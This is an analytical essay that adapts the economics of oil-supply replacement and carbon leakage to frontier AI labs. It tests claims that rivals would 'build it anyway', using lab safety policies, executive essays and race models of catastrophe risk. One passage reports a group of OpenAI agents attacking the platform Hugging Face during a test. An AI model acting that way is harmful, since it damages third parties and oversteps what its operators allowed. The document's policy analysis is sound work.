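American and Dutch judges faced similar uncertainty about replacement but reached opposite results, partly because the burden of proof fell on different sides. In the Wyoming case, the agency had to support its claim of complete replacement. In the Shell case, Milieudefensie had to show that the order it sought would reduce emissions. Without a reliable estimate, the side with the burden of proof tends to lose. Arguably, that burden should fall on whoever makes the more extreme claim, since a replacement rate of exactly 1 needs much stronger assumptions than a rate of about a half. The UK government comes close to this when it asks developers for evidence that their output would replace other supplies.

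A rule of this kind can accept a range instead of a precise figure. The judges in the Liberty case asked for an estimate or a proper explanation of why one was impossible, and an agency can meet that standard with a range. It has to publish the assumptions behind the range, particularly how buyers respond to price and whether the model includes foreign buyers. Because Lazarus and Erickson had published their method, a critic could question one of its inputs, and they conceded that the replacement rate for Keystone XL could be twice as high at a lower oil price.

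Having an outsider do the modelling helps less than people might expect. The EU based its leakage list on public statistics, not company claims, but it still gave free allowances to many companies that had no plans to leave, because nobody had checked whether trade intensity predicted relocation. Researchers at universities and institutes depend on funders who may also want a particular answer. It is probably more useful to require that both sides be able to rerun the calculation, and to agree on the elasticities before anyone knows which project those values will favour.

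## What do AI replacement claims assert, and what number would make them true?

AI labs make replacement claims in safety policies and in essays by their leaders. These claims vary in strength, and some well-known passages are not really about replacement.

### What the labs have written

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's earlier commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what others do, and separately those it thinks the whole industry needs but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the field's pace and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen.

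Anthropic (2026) gave another reason for the change, which is that a single company may be unable to meet the strictest standards. It cited the research institute RAND, which considers full protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". This reason concerns what a lab can do, so it would hold even if nobody replaced the lab's output.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a firmer claim in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He reasoned that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and needs little more than data and computing power. He added that if every company in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as affirming a commitment to race.

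Other labs have written similar ideas into their safety rules. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards are much less effective unless all leading developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

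OpenAI's clause applies only once a rival's system exists, which anyone can check if the model has been released. A prediction is harder to check because nobody can observe what a competitor would have built if another lab had stopped.

Anthropic has a procedure, called marginal risk analysis, for arguing that its models add relatively little to the risks other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. If it relies on this argument, it must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major part in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, must approve. These requirements would give readers some idea of how dangerous each lab's models are, but they do not include an estimate of how much more the rivals would build if Anthropic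 stopped.

A new model can add risk even when a comparable one is already on the market. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting round the safeguards on each of two equally capable models, and the chances are independent. The second model then raises the attacker's overall chance of success from 10 to 19 per cent.

### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

Amodei has also asked governments to restrain all the leading labs at once. In June 2026, he called for governments to have the power to block dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he proposed a three-step slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The only step Anthropic would take alone is giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limits on the rate of progress would need coordination between the labs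 and then between countries.

These proposals are consistent with a high replacement rate for a single lab, because a rule that covers every capable lab leaves nobody to replace the lost output. Leakage similarly falls when more oil producers cut output together. The proposals are harder to reconcile with the January essay, in which he called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". By September he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

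In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. These two objections need different evidence, because feasibility depends on what rivals would do, while desirability also depends on the benefits of AI, which a replacement rate does not measure.

Others in the industry share at least part of this view. According to The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 people at leading labs signed an open letter in July 2026 arguing that competitive pressure prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. This is a claim about incentives. A producer that closes an oil field loses the income whether others replace a tenth of the oil or all of it, so we can't infer how much the world would gain if a lab stopped from what the lab would lose.

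### Three claims in one sentence

"Others will build it anyway" can mean that rivals would produce as much capability as the lab gives up, produce it about as soon, or produce it less safely. People often assert all three together, but each needs a separate estimate.

The claim about quantity is fully true only if the replacement rate is 1. The claim about timing is true only if the delay is close to zero. The claim about safety is true if the lab's risk intensity is lower than its replacements'. None of these claims alone shows that stopping would make the world more dangerous. Stopping would change nothing if rivals replaced everything just as quickly and safely, and it would help if they were less safe but replaced very little.

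Anthropic has long combined the claims about quantity and safety. Lawfare quotes it describing its strategy as a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. "Coming regardless" implies a replacement rate of about 1, and the preference for safety-focused labs is a claim about risk intensity.

According to So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, leaders of AI companies regularly acknowledge a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and excuse themselves by saying they can race more safely than their rivals. The lab with the highest risk intensity is wrong about this, and its exit would reduce total risk even if other labs replaced all its output.

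### The break-even condition

Prest and colleagues' equation for the emissions from a withdrawn barrel can be adapted to a lab by replacing emissions intensity with risk intensity. For each unit of capability the lab gives up:

change in risk = −(lab's risk intensity) + L × (rivals' risk intensity)

Stopping therefore lowers total risk unless:

L > lab's risk intensity / rivals' risk intensity

This adaptation does not come from Prest and colleagues or from any lab. It assumes that risk can be added up across labs like tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is a large simplification.

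If a lab's risk intensity is 80 per cent of its rivals', its exit increases total risk only when the replacement rate is above 0.8. At a replacement rate of 0.5, exit increases total risk only if the lab's risk intensity is less than half its rivals'. The table shows how much total risk changes when a lab that contributes 100 units of risk stops.

| Lab's risk intensity as a share of its rivals' | L = 0.5 | L = 0.8 | L = 0.95 |
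|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −50 | −20 | −5 |
| 80% | −38 | 0 | +19 |
| 50% | 0 | +60 | +90 |
| 25% | +100 | +220 | +280 |

The argument for producing oil from relatively clean fields has the same structure. Closing average European fields would raise emissions only if other producers replaced more than 74 per cent of the oil with crude from Canada's oil sands, or more than 92 per cent with crude of average quality. Most central estimates of the replacement rate are well below both figures.

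The replacement argument could hold for AI at a much lower replacement rate than for oil. Most of a barrel's emissions come from burning it, so even a barrel extracted without any emissions would cause about 0.75 times the emissions of an average barrel. AI risk has no comparable minimum. A lab whose safeguards reliably stopped people from using its models to make weapons might carry a tenth of the risk of a rival without safeguards, and its exit would then increase total risk at any replacement rate above 0.1.

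However, nobody has a measure of risk intensity comparable to kilograms per barrel, and the available evidence on the labs' relative safety is mostly qualitative. For example, a pseudonymous critic of Anthropic on the forum LessWrong concedes that the company's models are "obviously less prosaically misaligned" than OpenAI's, meaning that they misbehave less in the ways familiar from today's systems (CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*).

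Accidents also offer some evidence. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. Amodei warned against treating this as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The lower severity elsewhere suggests a ratio below 1, but the spread of incidents across companies gives some reason to doubt that it is very far below.

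The ratio also depends on which rivals expand. As with oil, the rivals' risk intensity should be an average weighted by how much extra each produces. Suppose a rival that is just as careful replaces half of a lab's output, and one with twice the risk intensity replaces the other half. The rivals' average is then 1.5 times the lab's, and the break-even replacement rate is 0.67. If Anthropic's customers mostly went to its more careful rivals, a comparison with the least careful developer would make its exit look worse than it is.

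### How long would the world wait?

Amodei wrote that others would build the technology "nearly" as fast, so most of the benefit of stopping would come from the short delay. One early case gives a rough idea of its length. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began to deploy Claude in 2023. By then, according to *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller.

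Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude may have delayed public access to a capable chatbot by about half a year. OpenAI was working on its own timetable, so its release did not depend on higher prices or unserved customers, as an oil producer's extra output would. But the case shows only how soon one rival arrived, and the size of the delay depends on how Claude compared with ChatGPT and whether Anthropic would otherwise have released it at once.

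CA23 estimates that Anthropic is on course for a lead of less than a month by the time its systems are about as capable as it can safely control. If, for illustration, the lead were one month and rivals could serve all the lab's customers as soon as they caught up, a lab that stopped in January would leave its customers without service only until February. Rivals would replace 11 of the 12 months of service in the first year, a replacement rate of 92 per cent, and the rate over two years would be 96 per cent. At either rate, a lab with 80 per cent of its rivals' risk intensity would increase the total risk by stopping.

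A short lead thus supports the replacement claim, but it weakens a common reason for staying at the frontier. CA23 describes Anthropic's apparent strategy as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then pausing to spend its lead on research into making AI safe. In *Against SURA* (2026; SURA is short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the blogger Scott Alexander defends such a plan as a fallback in case governments fail to agree on a worldwide pause. He argues that a careful lab that stops on principle gives up its place in the race and gains almost nothing if the race continues.

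Alexander's examples are leads of two and six months. A six-month lead gives a lab time to work on safety, but if the lab had stopped instead, its customers would have waited six months, and the replacement rate over the year would be 50 per cent on the same assumptions. With a lead of a few weeks, neither stopping nor having been ahead achieves much. A defender of the strategy cannot easily claim both that rivals are close behind and that the lead will give labs useful time, except by hoping that careful labs will slow down together.

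Anthropic recently offered to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve the capabilities of later models, according to a passage of Amodei's November essay quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Häggström, a mathematician, finds the offer wholly inadequate. He considers a case in which the process takes six more generations of Claude, so the waits would total 12 weeks.

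Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that the company is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He adds that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own. The company is therefore volunteering about a fifth of the delay it would accept under a rule that also bound its rivals. The gap suggests how far it fears falling behind them, but not how much of its output they would replace.

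### Do rivals race because the lab is there?

The 92 per cent rate assumes that rivals would build at the same speed with or without the lab. Critics of Anthropic dispute this, and their argument is the most serious challenge to the replacement claim. If a lab's presence makes its rivals build faster, its exit also reduces their output, which lowers the replacement rate.

This worry appeared earlier in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*. A commenter there reported hearing from an employee that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front so its research would be relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter doubted even that strategy, and thought it mattered more how likely Anthropic was to accelerate competition and how bad that would be.

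Anthropic has since moved to the front. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who had left the company about three months earlier, argues that it has significantly accelerated the race in three ways: it has improved the best available models, Chinese developers have advanced through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and competition from Anthropic has pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic's distrust of its rivals and of China has hampered cooperation, but credits the company with useful safety research and some costly unilateral decisions.

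A modest effect of this kind could reverse the result. Suppose rivals would take three months to reach the capability instead of one, because they would no longer have the lab's competition or its models to learn from. The lab's customers would then go without for three months of the year, making the replacement rate 75 per cent. If the lab had 80 per cent of its rivals' risk intensity, stopping would then reduce risk. The true replacement rate would be even lower, because the rivals' own customers would also wait longer.

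Distillation supports the critics more clearly than competitive pressure does. If Claude did not exist, a developer could not learn from its outputs, though it could learn from another lab's model. OpenAI and Google would still race each other without Claude, and a fourth or fifth competitor probably adds less pressure than the second did. Researchers have modeled how much rivals in an AI race respond to one lab's speed.

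In his November essay, Amodei accepts part of the criticism, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he argues that Anthropic's example makes other labs safer. He says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. CA23 agrees that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices.

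The break-even condition omits this influence because it counts only the output that rivals add. If Anthropic's example makes its rivals safer, its exit could raise the risk of everything they already produce. Suppose rivals produce four times as much capability as the lab, the lab has 80 per cent of their risk intensity, and they would replace half its output. If the lab's output and the rivals' risk per unit are both set at 1, the lab's exit removes 0.8 units of risk and adds 0.5, a net fall of 0.3. But if rivals became 10 per cent riskier without the lab's example, their 4.5 units of output would add another 0.45, and total risk would rise by 0.15. An increase of about 7 per cent would cancel the benefit of stopping.

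This is a better argument for Anthropic's existence than the replacement claim, because it can work even if rivals would replace little of Anthropic's work. But it is hard to test, because labs might have adopted safety policies anyway, in response to governments or their own employees, and a published policy is weak evidence of lower risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and that its safety standards are still far too low. Amodei himself says that a lab can influence others without leading, though less powerfully. If so, a lab could keep much of this influence while slowing down.

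### A pause that ends if nobody follows

A lab can pause without leaving the race for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a lab stops capabilities research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if other labs do not pause in response. The lab can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is simpler than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

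Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes a similar proposal for countries. He thinks it would be best to pause research and development soon, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing its lead.

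A short, conditional pause limits the damage if the replacement rate is high, and others might cut back too, which would make the rate negative. A lab that pauses would fall behind, so the length of the pause matters, and a lab that expects to resume may not persuade anyone that it is serious. Critics of unilateral restraint still need to explain why such a pause would be worse than none, and a high long-run replacement rate is not enough to show that.

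### Who benefits from a high number

AI labs, like oil companies, gain from a high replacement rate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for pacing it. The company was preparing to go public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

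The interest can affect beliefs as well as public statements. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has an institutional incentive to be pessimistic about its competitors, since the more it trusts them, the harder it is to justify its own speed on safety grounds. Employees who see their work as altruistic have a personal reason to avoid thinking it does harm. A low opinion of rivals enters the break-even condition as a high risk intensity for them, which reduces the replacement rate needed to justify continuing. The bias would therefore affect the ratio as well as L.

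The same company has to tell investors that it offers something competitors cannot quickly copy, since its value depends partly on that, but according to the replacement claim they can. Both could be true, because a lab can take a large share of a market that would have grown just as fast without it. But evidence that customers pay more for a lab's models, or wait for them, would count against a replacement rate of 1.

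Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced the 14-day wait and the training delay. If investors had expected rivals to take much of its business during the delay, the price should have fallen. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, because the measures were small and investors may have been reacting to the prospect of a law that would slow the other labs too.

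## Which assumptions of the oil model fail for frontier AI?

Economists can estimate a replacement rate for oil from two elasticities because the oil market is relatively simple. Barrels from different countries are much alike and sell at roughly the same price. Many producers respond to that price, and when one of them closes a field, the others can drill as well as before. The damage to the climate depends on how much oil the world burns, whoever produced it. Frontier AI lacks each of these features to some degree, and the resulting errors go in different directions.

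### Customers who need the best model

A refinery that loses a cargo of Norwegian crude can usually buy something similar, but a customer who loses access to an AI model may find no equivalent. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) analyse a company that sells access to a large language model. They assume each customer has a minimum quality below which a model is no use to them. Someone who wants a summary of their emails might accept an old model, while a company looking for obscure security flaws might need the best one available.

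Suppose 100 companies pay for the best model, and the next-best model is good enough for only 70 of them. If the leading lab stops, rivals can replace 70 per cent of its service immediately, but they cannot replace the rest until one of them builds a better model. Dangerous uses, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, may also tend to need the best model. If they do, and if the rivals are equally careful, the lab's exit would temporarily remove more than 30 per cent of the risk from its model.

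Estimates of carbon leakage can depend heavily on whether a model treats different products as identical. Gerlagh and Kuik (2007), in *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers*, collected leakage rates from models of the world economy. Most were between 2 and 21 per cent, but one simulation gave 115 per cent. It treated energy-intensive goods from different countries as perfect substitutes, so almost all their production moved to countries without climate policies, where factories used energy less efficiently. Another run of the same model gave 20 per cent, though the two runs also differed in a second setting. Treating a rival's AI model as equivalent to the lab's would similarly overstate replacement, except for customers whose needs a weaker model already meets.

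### Replacement without a price rise

The oil formula relies on a single world price, but a unit of AI capability has no such price. Developers charge by the token, a small piece of text. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of these prices, found that models that reason before answering cost 31.5 times as much on average as models that do not.

If a lab stops offering a service, a rival with idle chips may be able to take on its customers without raising prices. Supply would then be effectively unlimited at one price, which is implausible for oil but could hold for AI services for a while. In that case, supply elasticities like those for oil would understate how much of the lab's service rivals replace.

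In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of competing labs, Gan (2026) points out that a lab uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. A rival whose chips are all in use may therefore have to slow down its next model if it takes on a departing lab's customers, at least until it can rent the chips that lab no longer uses. Replacement could then be high for current services but low for future capabilities, so an estimate has to specify which it measures.

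### Few producers, who watch each other

The oil formula is meant for small withdrawals, such as Norway's, but AI companies are much larger relative to their market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, but even the lower figure corresponds to a market of about five equal-sized companies.

There are few enough frontier AI labs that they respond to one another as well as to prices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's capabilities and adjust their own speed in response. One may slow down because the other has, even if prices don't change. If labs behave like this, the replacement rate could be lower than any price-based estimate, or even negative. It could also be higher, if rivals see a chance to take the lead and speed up. A formula in which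 firms respond only to price leaves out both possibilities.

OPEC members hold back oil that they could sell at a profit in order to keep the price high. *The Environmental Benefits of OPEC’s Collusive Behavior* (2025), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes an estimate that this restraint cut emissions by 67.7 billion tons between 1970 and 2021, compared with a simulated competitive market. The high price moved some production to countries whose oil takes more energy to extract, but the fall in consumption had a larger effect on emissions.

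De Cannière (2025), in *Pump it?*, used cost and output data from more than 20,000 oil fields to estimate how well OPEC coordinated between 1990 and 2019, and found that the cartel could have been roughly five times as effective. It did better when demand was booming. So neither a perfectly competitive market nor a perfectly disciplined cartel describes the oil market well.

Economists have dealt with market power by changing the model. Doing so hardly altered Fæhn and colleagues' estimate for Norway, but it changed the sign of leakage in *Unilateral Climate Policy* (Bohringer, Rosendahl and Schneider, 2014), which concerns limits on fossil-fuel use. With OPEC as a dominant producer, leakage through the oil market could be negative, presumably because the cartel would cut output to protect the price as demand fell. A leading AI lab might likewise slow down when a rival leaves, because it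 has less fear of being overtaken, or it might expand to win the rival's customers. Its choice would depend on its goals, which elasticities do not measure.

### Knowledge that spreads between producers

Rivals learn from an AI lab's papers and products, so they lose a source of new methods when it stops, whereas closing an oil field does not make other companies worse at drilling. This loss lowers the replacement rate, while staff who take their knowledge to a competitor raise it.

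Even a small slowdown in rivals' own work can outweigh a lot of replacement, because together they produce much more than the lab does. Suppose the rivals produce 4 units of capability and the lab produces 1, of which they would replace 0.6. If they progress 10 per cent less without the lab's methods, they lose 0.4 units of their own, and the net replacement rate is 20 per cent. A 15 per cent slowdown brings the rate to zero, and a larger one makes it negative. Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately, so all labs share one frontier and each lab's research moves everyone forward. A lab that publishes nothing teaches its rivals much less, though they can still study its products.

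Climate economics has a model of knowledge transfer, but it concerns cuts in emissions, not oil output. Countries that have to emit less develop energy-saving equipment. If foreign companies adopt it, they burn less fuel too, which offsets some of the leakage. Gerlagh and Kuik added this effect to a model of the world economy and simulated the Kyoto Protocol. Without technology transfer, leakage was 13.8 per cent if the United States and Australia took part and 16.8 per cent if they did not. When Gerlagh and Kuik assumed that part of the shift away from fuel came from new technology that spread freely abroad, leakage became negative once that part reached 20 to 30 per cent. About half of the leakage in the original simulation came from China and India, where emissions were especially sensitive to the new technology. The published version, *Spill or leak?* (2014), also finds negative leakage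 at moderate levels of transfer.

Whether leakage turns negative depends on how easily fuel supply adjusts to price. In a simpler version of the model, with a supply elasticity of 2, new technology has to account for at least 28 per cent of the shift away from fuel before leakage turns negative. With an elasticity of 0.1, it would have to account for more than 500 per cent, which is impossible. If producers pump almost the same amount at any price, someone will burn that fuel, however efficient the equipment. Gerlagh and Kuik also assumed that technology spreads freely instead of measuring how far it does.

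The closest counterpart in AI is a lab that pauses its work on capabilities, moves the staff to safety research and shares what they find. Rivals that adopted the methods would make all their models safer, including those they would have built anyway. But they have less reason to adopt them than a foreign factory has to adopt energy-saving equipment, which cuts its bills, because a safety method may raise a lab's costs or slow its models down. Rivals would be most likely to adopt methods that also make models more reliable for customers.

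### Risk from the leader or from everyone

The break-even condition for a lab's exit adds up risk across labs, as one would add up carbon dioxide emissions. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that the danger depends only on the most capable firm. In their model, the danger starts when that firm's capability passes a safety threshold, and it grows with the gap between the two. The threshold rises steadily as research and institutions improve.

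Suppose two firms have models with capabilities of 10 and 9, and risk is proportional to how far the most capable model exceeds a threshold of 8. If the leader had never built its model, the excess would be 1 instead of 2, so the risk would be half as large. If the second firm had never built its model, the risk would not change, even if nobody replaced any of its output. Adding up risk by output therefore overstates how much risk falls when a lab behind the frontier stops.

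Gan instead counts the danger from each lab's models separately, so more labs can mean more risk. Which approach is better probably depends on the harm. If the main danger is that people lose control of the most capable system, the leading lab matters most. If the main danger is misuse, the total across labs matters more, because an attacker who fails to get past one model's safeguards can try another model.

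### Barrels stay in the ground, but models arrive later

Suppose a country leaves 100 million barrels of oil in the ground and other producers replace 56 million of them. Decades later, the world will still have burned 44 million fewer barrels, provided no later government has reopened the field. Now suppose a lab decides not to train a model and a rival reaches the same capability three months later. The lab's decision delays that capability by three months and makes no difference to the world's capability after that.

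The model's replacement rate therefore rises with the measurement period, from 0 over the first three months to 95 per cent over five years, so the length of the delay is more informative than any single rate.

Such a delay would hardly matter for carbon dioxide, but for AI it can matter if people use the time well. In Gan's model, safety research accumulates month by month and makes every later model less dangerous. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a year of this research cuts the danger at each later level of capability by nearly two-thirds. But slowing down can also add risk. If all the danger came from having powerful models in use, and none from training stronger ones, a slower transition could mean more months of exposure.

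The contrast has exceptions. A delay can become permanent if governments agree on a common rule in the meantime, and a barrel left in the ground can be burned later if the price rises enough. Still, oil allows a remedy that AI does not. Fæhn and colleagues cite work by the economist Bård Harstad showing that a group of countries could avoid leakage entirely by buying the foreign deposits that a higher price would bring into production and leaving them untouched. This works in theory because a deposit is in one place and has an owner, but nobody can buy up an idea that several labs are about to discover independently.

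*Supply‐ versus Demand‐Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage* distinguishes leakage within one period from leakage between periods, when producers move their output to an earlier or later date. De Cannière finds that oil producers who expect a carbon tax to rise steeply pump more before it does, so emissions increase at first and fall later. Economists call this the green paradox. Labs that expect a law to limit training next year have a similar reason to train more this year, and an estimate that ignored this rush would overstate the law's effect.

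### Other ways to estimate the same thing

The replacement rate can still be applied to AI even though many of the oil model's assumptions fail, because its definition does not require a world price or identical products. Only the shortcut of calculating it from two elasticities requires those. Economists who study products that differ, such as cars, estimate the diversion ratio, which is the share of a product's buyers who would go to a particular rival if that product disappeared. Economists who study races calculate how fast each competitor moves given the speed of the others, as Gan and Fudenberg and Koh do for AI labs.

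A more serious objection is that the answer may depend too much on the choice of model. Oil economists face the same problem, since the estimated climate benefit of Norway restraining its oil production nearly disappears if OPEC defends a fixed price. They responded by looking for evidence of what OPEC does, and one result is De Cannière's estimate of OPEC's discipline.

Researchers have far less evidence about how AI labs respond to one another than about how oil producers do, so a reasonable range for the labs' replacement rate would be wider than the range for oil and might include negative values. That uncertainty does not favour perfect substitution. Someone who defends it on the grounds that AI is unlike oil would need to show that spare chips and departing staff raise the rate by more than customers' need for the best model and rivals' loss of ideas lower it.

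## What do models of an AI race predict when one lab holds back?

An economist can predict the replacement rate by slowing one lab in a model of an AI race and recalculating how fast its rivals would choose to go. Gan does this in the most detail, in a model where three labs compete for a prize and share the risk of a catastrophe.

### Three labs and one prize

The race in Gan's model starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to research into stronger models and another 5 per cent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A lab that devotes 50 per cent to research into stronger models finishes in 18 months, and one that devotes 25 per cent finishes in 22. The difference is only four months because quadrupling the computing power only doubles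 the speed of research, and because each lab's stock of chips doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more chips for the later stages.

If all three labs spend 50 per cent, the probability of a catastrophe before they finish is 75 per cent. That figure and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed most of the other inputs or fitted them to match. All the inputs are illustrative, so the model can show how rivalry and shared risk interact, but its percentages are not forecasts.

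If none of the three labs has a catastrophe, each keeps a set value whatever its rank, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55 per cent of the time instead of a third of the time.

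Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. A cumulative hazard of H corresponds to a 1 − e^(−H) probability of catastrophe, so a 75 per cent probability corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. With Gan's inputs, delay lowers the hazard because it gives safety research more time.

Three labs acting together would accept another month of delay if it cut the hazard by at least 0.0025, the fraction of value they lose by waiting a month at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. A lab racing against two others slows down only if the same month of delay, taken by all three, would cut the hazard by about 0.083, a threshold 33 times as high. A lab that slows alone reduces only its own third of the hazard, which triples the threshold to 0.0075. The remaining 0.075 arises because each month of delay improves its rivals' chances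 of winning the prize.

A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would cut research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, stretch the race from 18 months to 69 and lower the probability of catastrophe to about 6 per cent. If the rule could delay the labs by at most 12 months, the probability would be 47 per cent. If a lottery awarded the prize, so that speed gave no advantage, the labs would slow down nearly as much without any rule, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12 per cent.

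The prize matters less if the danger is smaller. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, Gan estimates that the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating that share. If the probability is 25 per cent, the prize accounts for 44 per cent of the gap.

### When rivals slow down and when they speed up

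If one lab slows a little, its rivals become more likely to win, which gives them one reason to hurry more and one to hurry less. First, a head start improves a lab's chance of winning most when that chance is near one half. With three evenly matched labs, each rival starts at one third, so as its chance rises toward one half, another month's lead adds more to it. Second, a rival with a better chance of winning has more to lose in a catastrophe, so the same gain is smaller relative to what it already expects.

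When the labs start out level and one slows slightly, its rivals also slow if the prize, divided by the value each lab keeps regardless, is more than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. If the ratio is smaller, they speed up. For two labs the threshold is 0, so a single rival always slows. For three labs it is 3, the ratio Gan assumes, so the others' speed would not change. The threshold is 8 for four labs and 15 for five, so restraint is more likely to make rivals speed up when there are more labs.

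The condition applies only to small changes. If a lab cuts back a lot, each rival's chance of winning the prize approaches one half. Another month of speed then gains the rival only slightly more than it did before, while its potential loss from a catastrophe keeps growing, so rivals slow down even at Gan's borderline ratio.

### When one lab nearly stops

Gan holds one lab's research at 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the level the common rule would set, and lets the other two labs choose their best response. The other two cut research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This fall is 27 per cent of the reduction under the common rule. Milder restraint achieves a similar share, 28 per cent if the lab uses 5 per cent of its computing power for research and 30 per cent if it uses 10.

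Gan does not report a replacement rate, so the figures below come from converting the published probabilities back into cumulative hazard, using the model's assumption that each lab causes a third of the hazard when all three move at the same speed.

| | Hazard from the lab that holds back | Hazard from its two rivals | Total hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.462 | 0.924 | 1.386 | 75% |
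| One lab nearly stops | 0.020 | 0.824 | 0.844 | 57% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 6% |

The lab gives up 0.442 of hazard and its rivals' contribution falls by 0.100, so the replacement rate is −0.100/0.442, or roughly −0.2. If the rivals had kept spending 50 per cent, the probability would have been 61 per cent. In this model, restraint by one lab achieves little because the other two stay in the race, not because they add hazard to replace what it gave up. With a negative rate, the break-even condition for a lab's exit can never favour staying in the race, however careful the lab is.

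The 27 per cent figure also understates one lab's contribution. Measured in cumulative hazard, the lab's restraint achieves about 41 per cent of the reduction that the common rule does (0.542 of 1.326). The figure based on probabilities is lower because the same cut in hazard reduces the probability less when the hazard is high.

A lab can have a good reason not to stop alone even if nobody would replace it. In Gan's payoff formula, the lab that nearly stops finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 per cent. Its expected payoff falls by roughly a fifth, while each rival's roughly doubles. Under the common rule, all three payoffs would more than triple. A company in this position would sensibly refuse to stop alone while asking for a rule that binds everyone, as Amodei has done.

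In the model, a voluntary promise to go slowly would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs would also raise the share used for research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk would fall only to 54 per cent. The model probably exaggerates this response, which leaves no computing power for customers, because its labs don't care about revenue from customers.

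### How much the result depends on the set-up

The replacement rate is negative partly because rivals in Gan's model cannot take over the resources of a lab that stops. Each lab has its own chips, and the one that stops uses them to serve its customers. In reality, some of its chips and staff might move to other labs.

Suppose the two rivals took over all the computing power the lab had used for research, so that each had the equivalent of 75 per cent of its own chips for research instead of 50. Gan calculates a risk of 79 per cent when all three labs race at that speed. Using the same conversion, the two rivals would cause a hazard of 1.05 instead of 0.924, a replacement rate of about 0.3. The probability of catastrophe would still fall, to about 66 per cent. The replacement rate is well below 1 because adding chips speeds up research less than proportionally.

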